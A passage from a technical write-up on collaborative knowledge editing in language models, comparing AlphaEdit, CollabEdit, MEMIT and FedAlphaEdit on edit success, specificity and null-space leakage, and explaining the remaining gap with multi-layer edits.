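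| Method | Edit success | Specificity | Share of the edit outside the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, all edits in one place | 97.1% | 64.4% | About 0 |
| AlphaEdit with CollabEdit's merge | 79.7% | 60.2% | 14% |
| AlphaEdit, average of the clients' edits | 31.2% | 77.2% | About 0 |
| AlphaEdit, sum of the clients' edits | 51.2% | 51.1% | About 0 |
| MEMIT with CollabEdit's merge | 90.8% | 64.3% | 26.5% |
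| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% | About 0 |

Averaging has the highest specificity in the table, but it divides every client's edit by ten. Sugawara and Okada attribute its score to weaker editing, much like the scaled-down edit in the two-key example. CollabEdit's merge of AlphaEdit edits is worse than editing in one place on both measures, so the difference can't be just a trade-off between strength and specificity.

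The last column does not predict behaviour well. Adding the edits together kept them inside the null space but gave the lowest specificity, while the merged MEMIT edits had over a quarter of their size outside it and preserved neighbouring answers about as well as AlphaEdit did in one place. Even inside the null space, a badly sized edit can do a lot of harm to keys outside the sample that defines that space.

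FedAlphaEdit's merge would be exact if each client edited one layer once. With several layers, a client's changes to lower layers alter the keys that reach upper layers, so the clients' statistics no longer match those from editing in one place. This probably explains the remaining 2.4-point gap in edit success. When Sugawara and Okada edited only one layer, the gap shrank to 0.1 points or less and specificity was identical.
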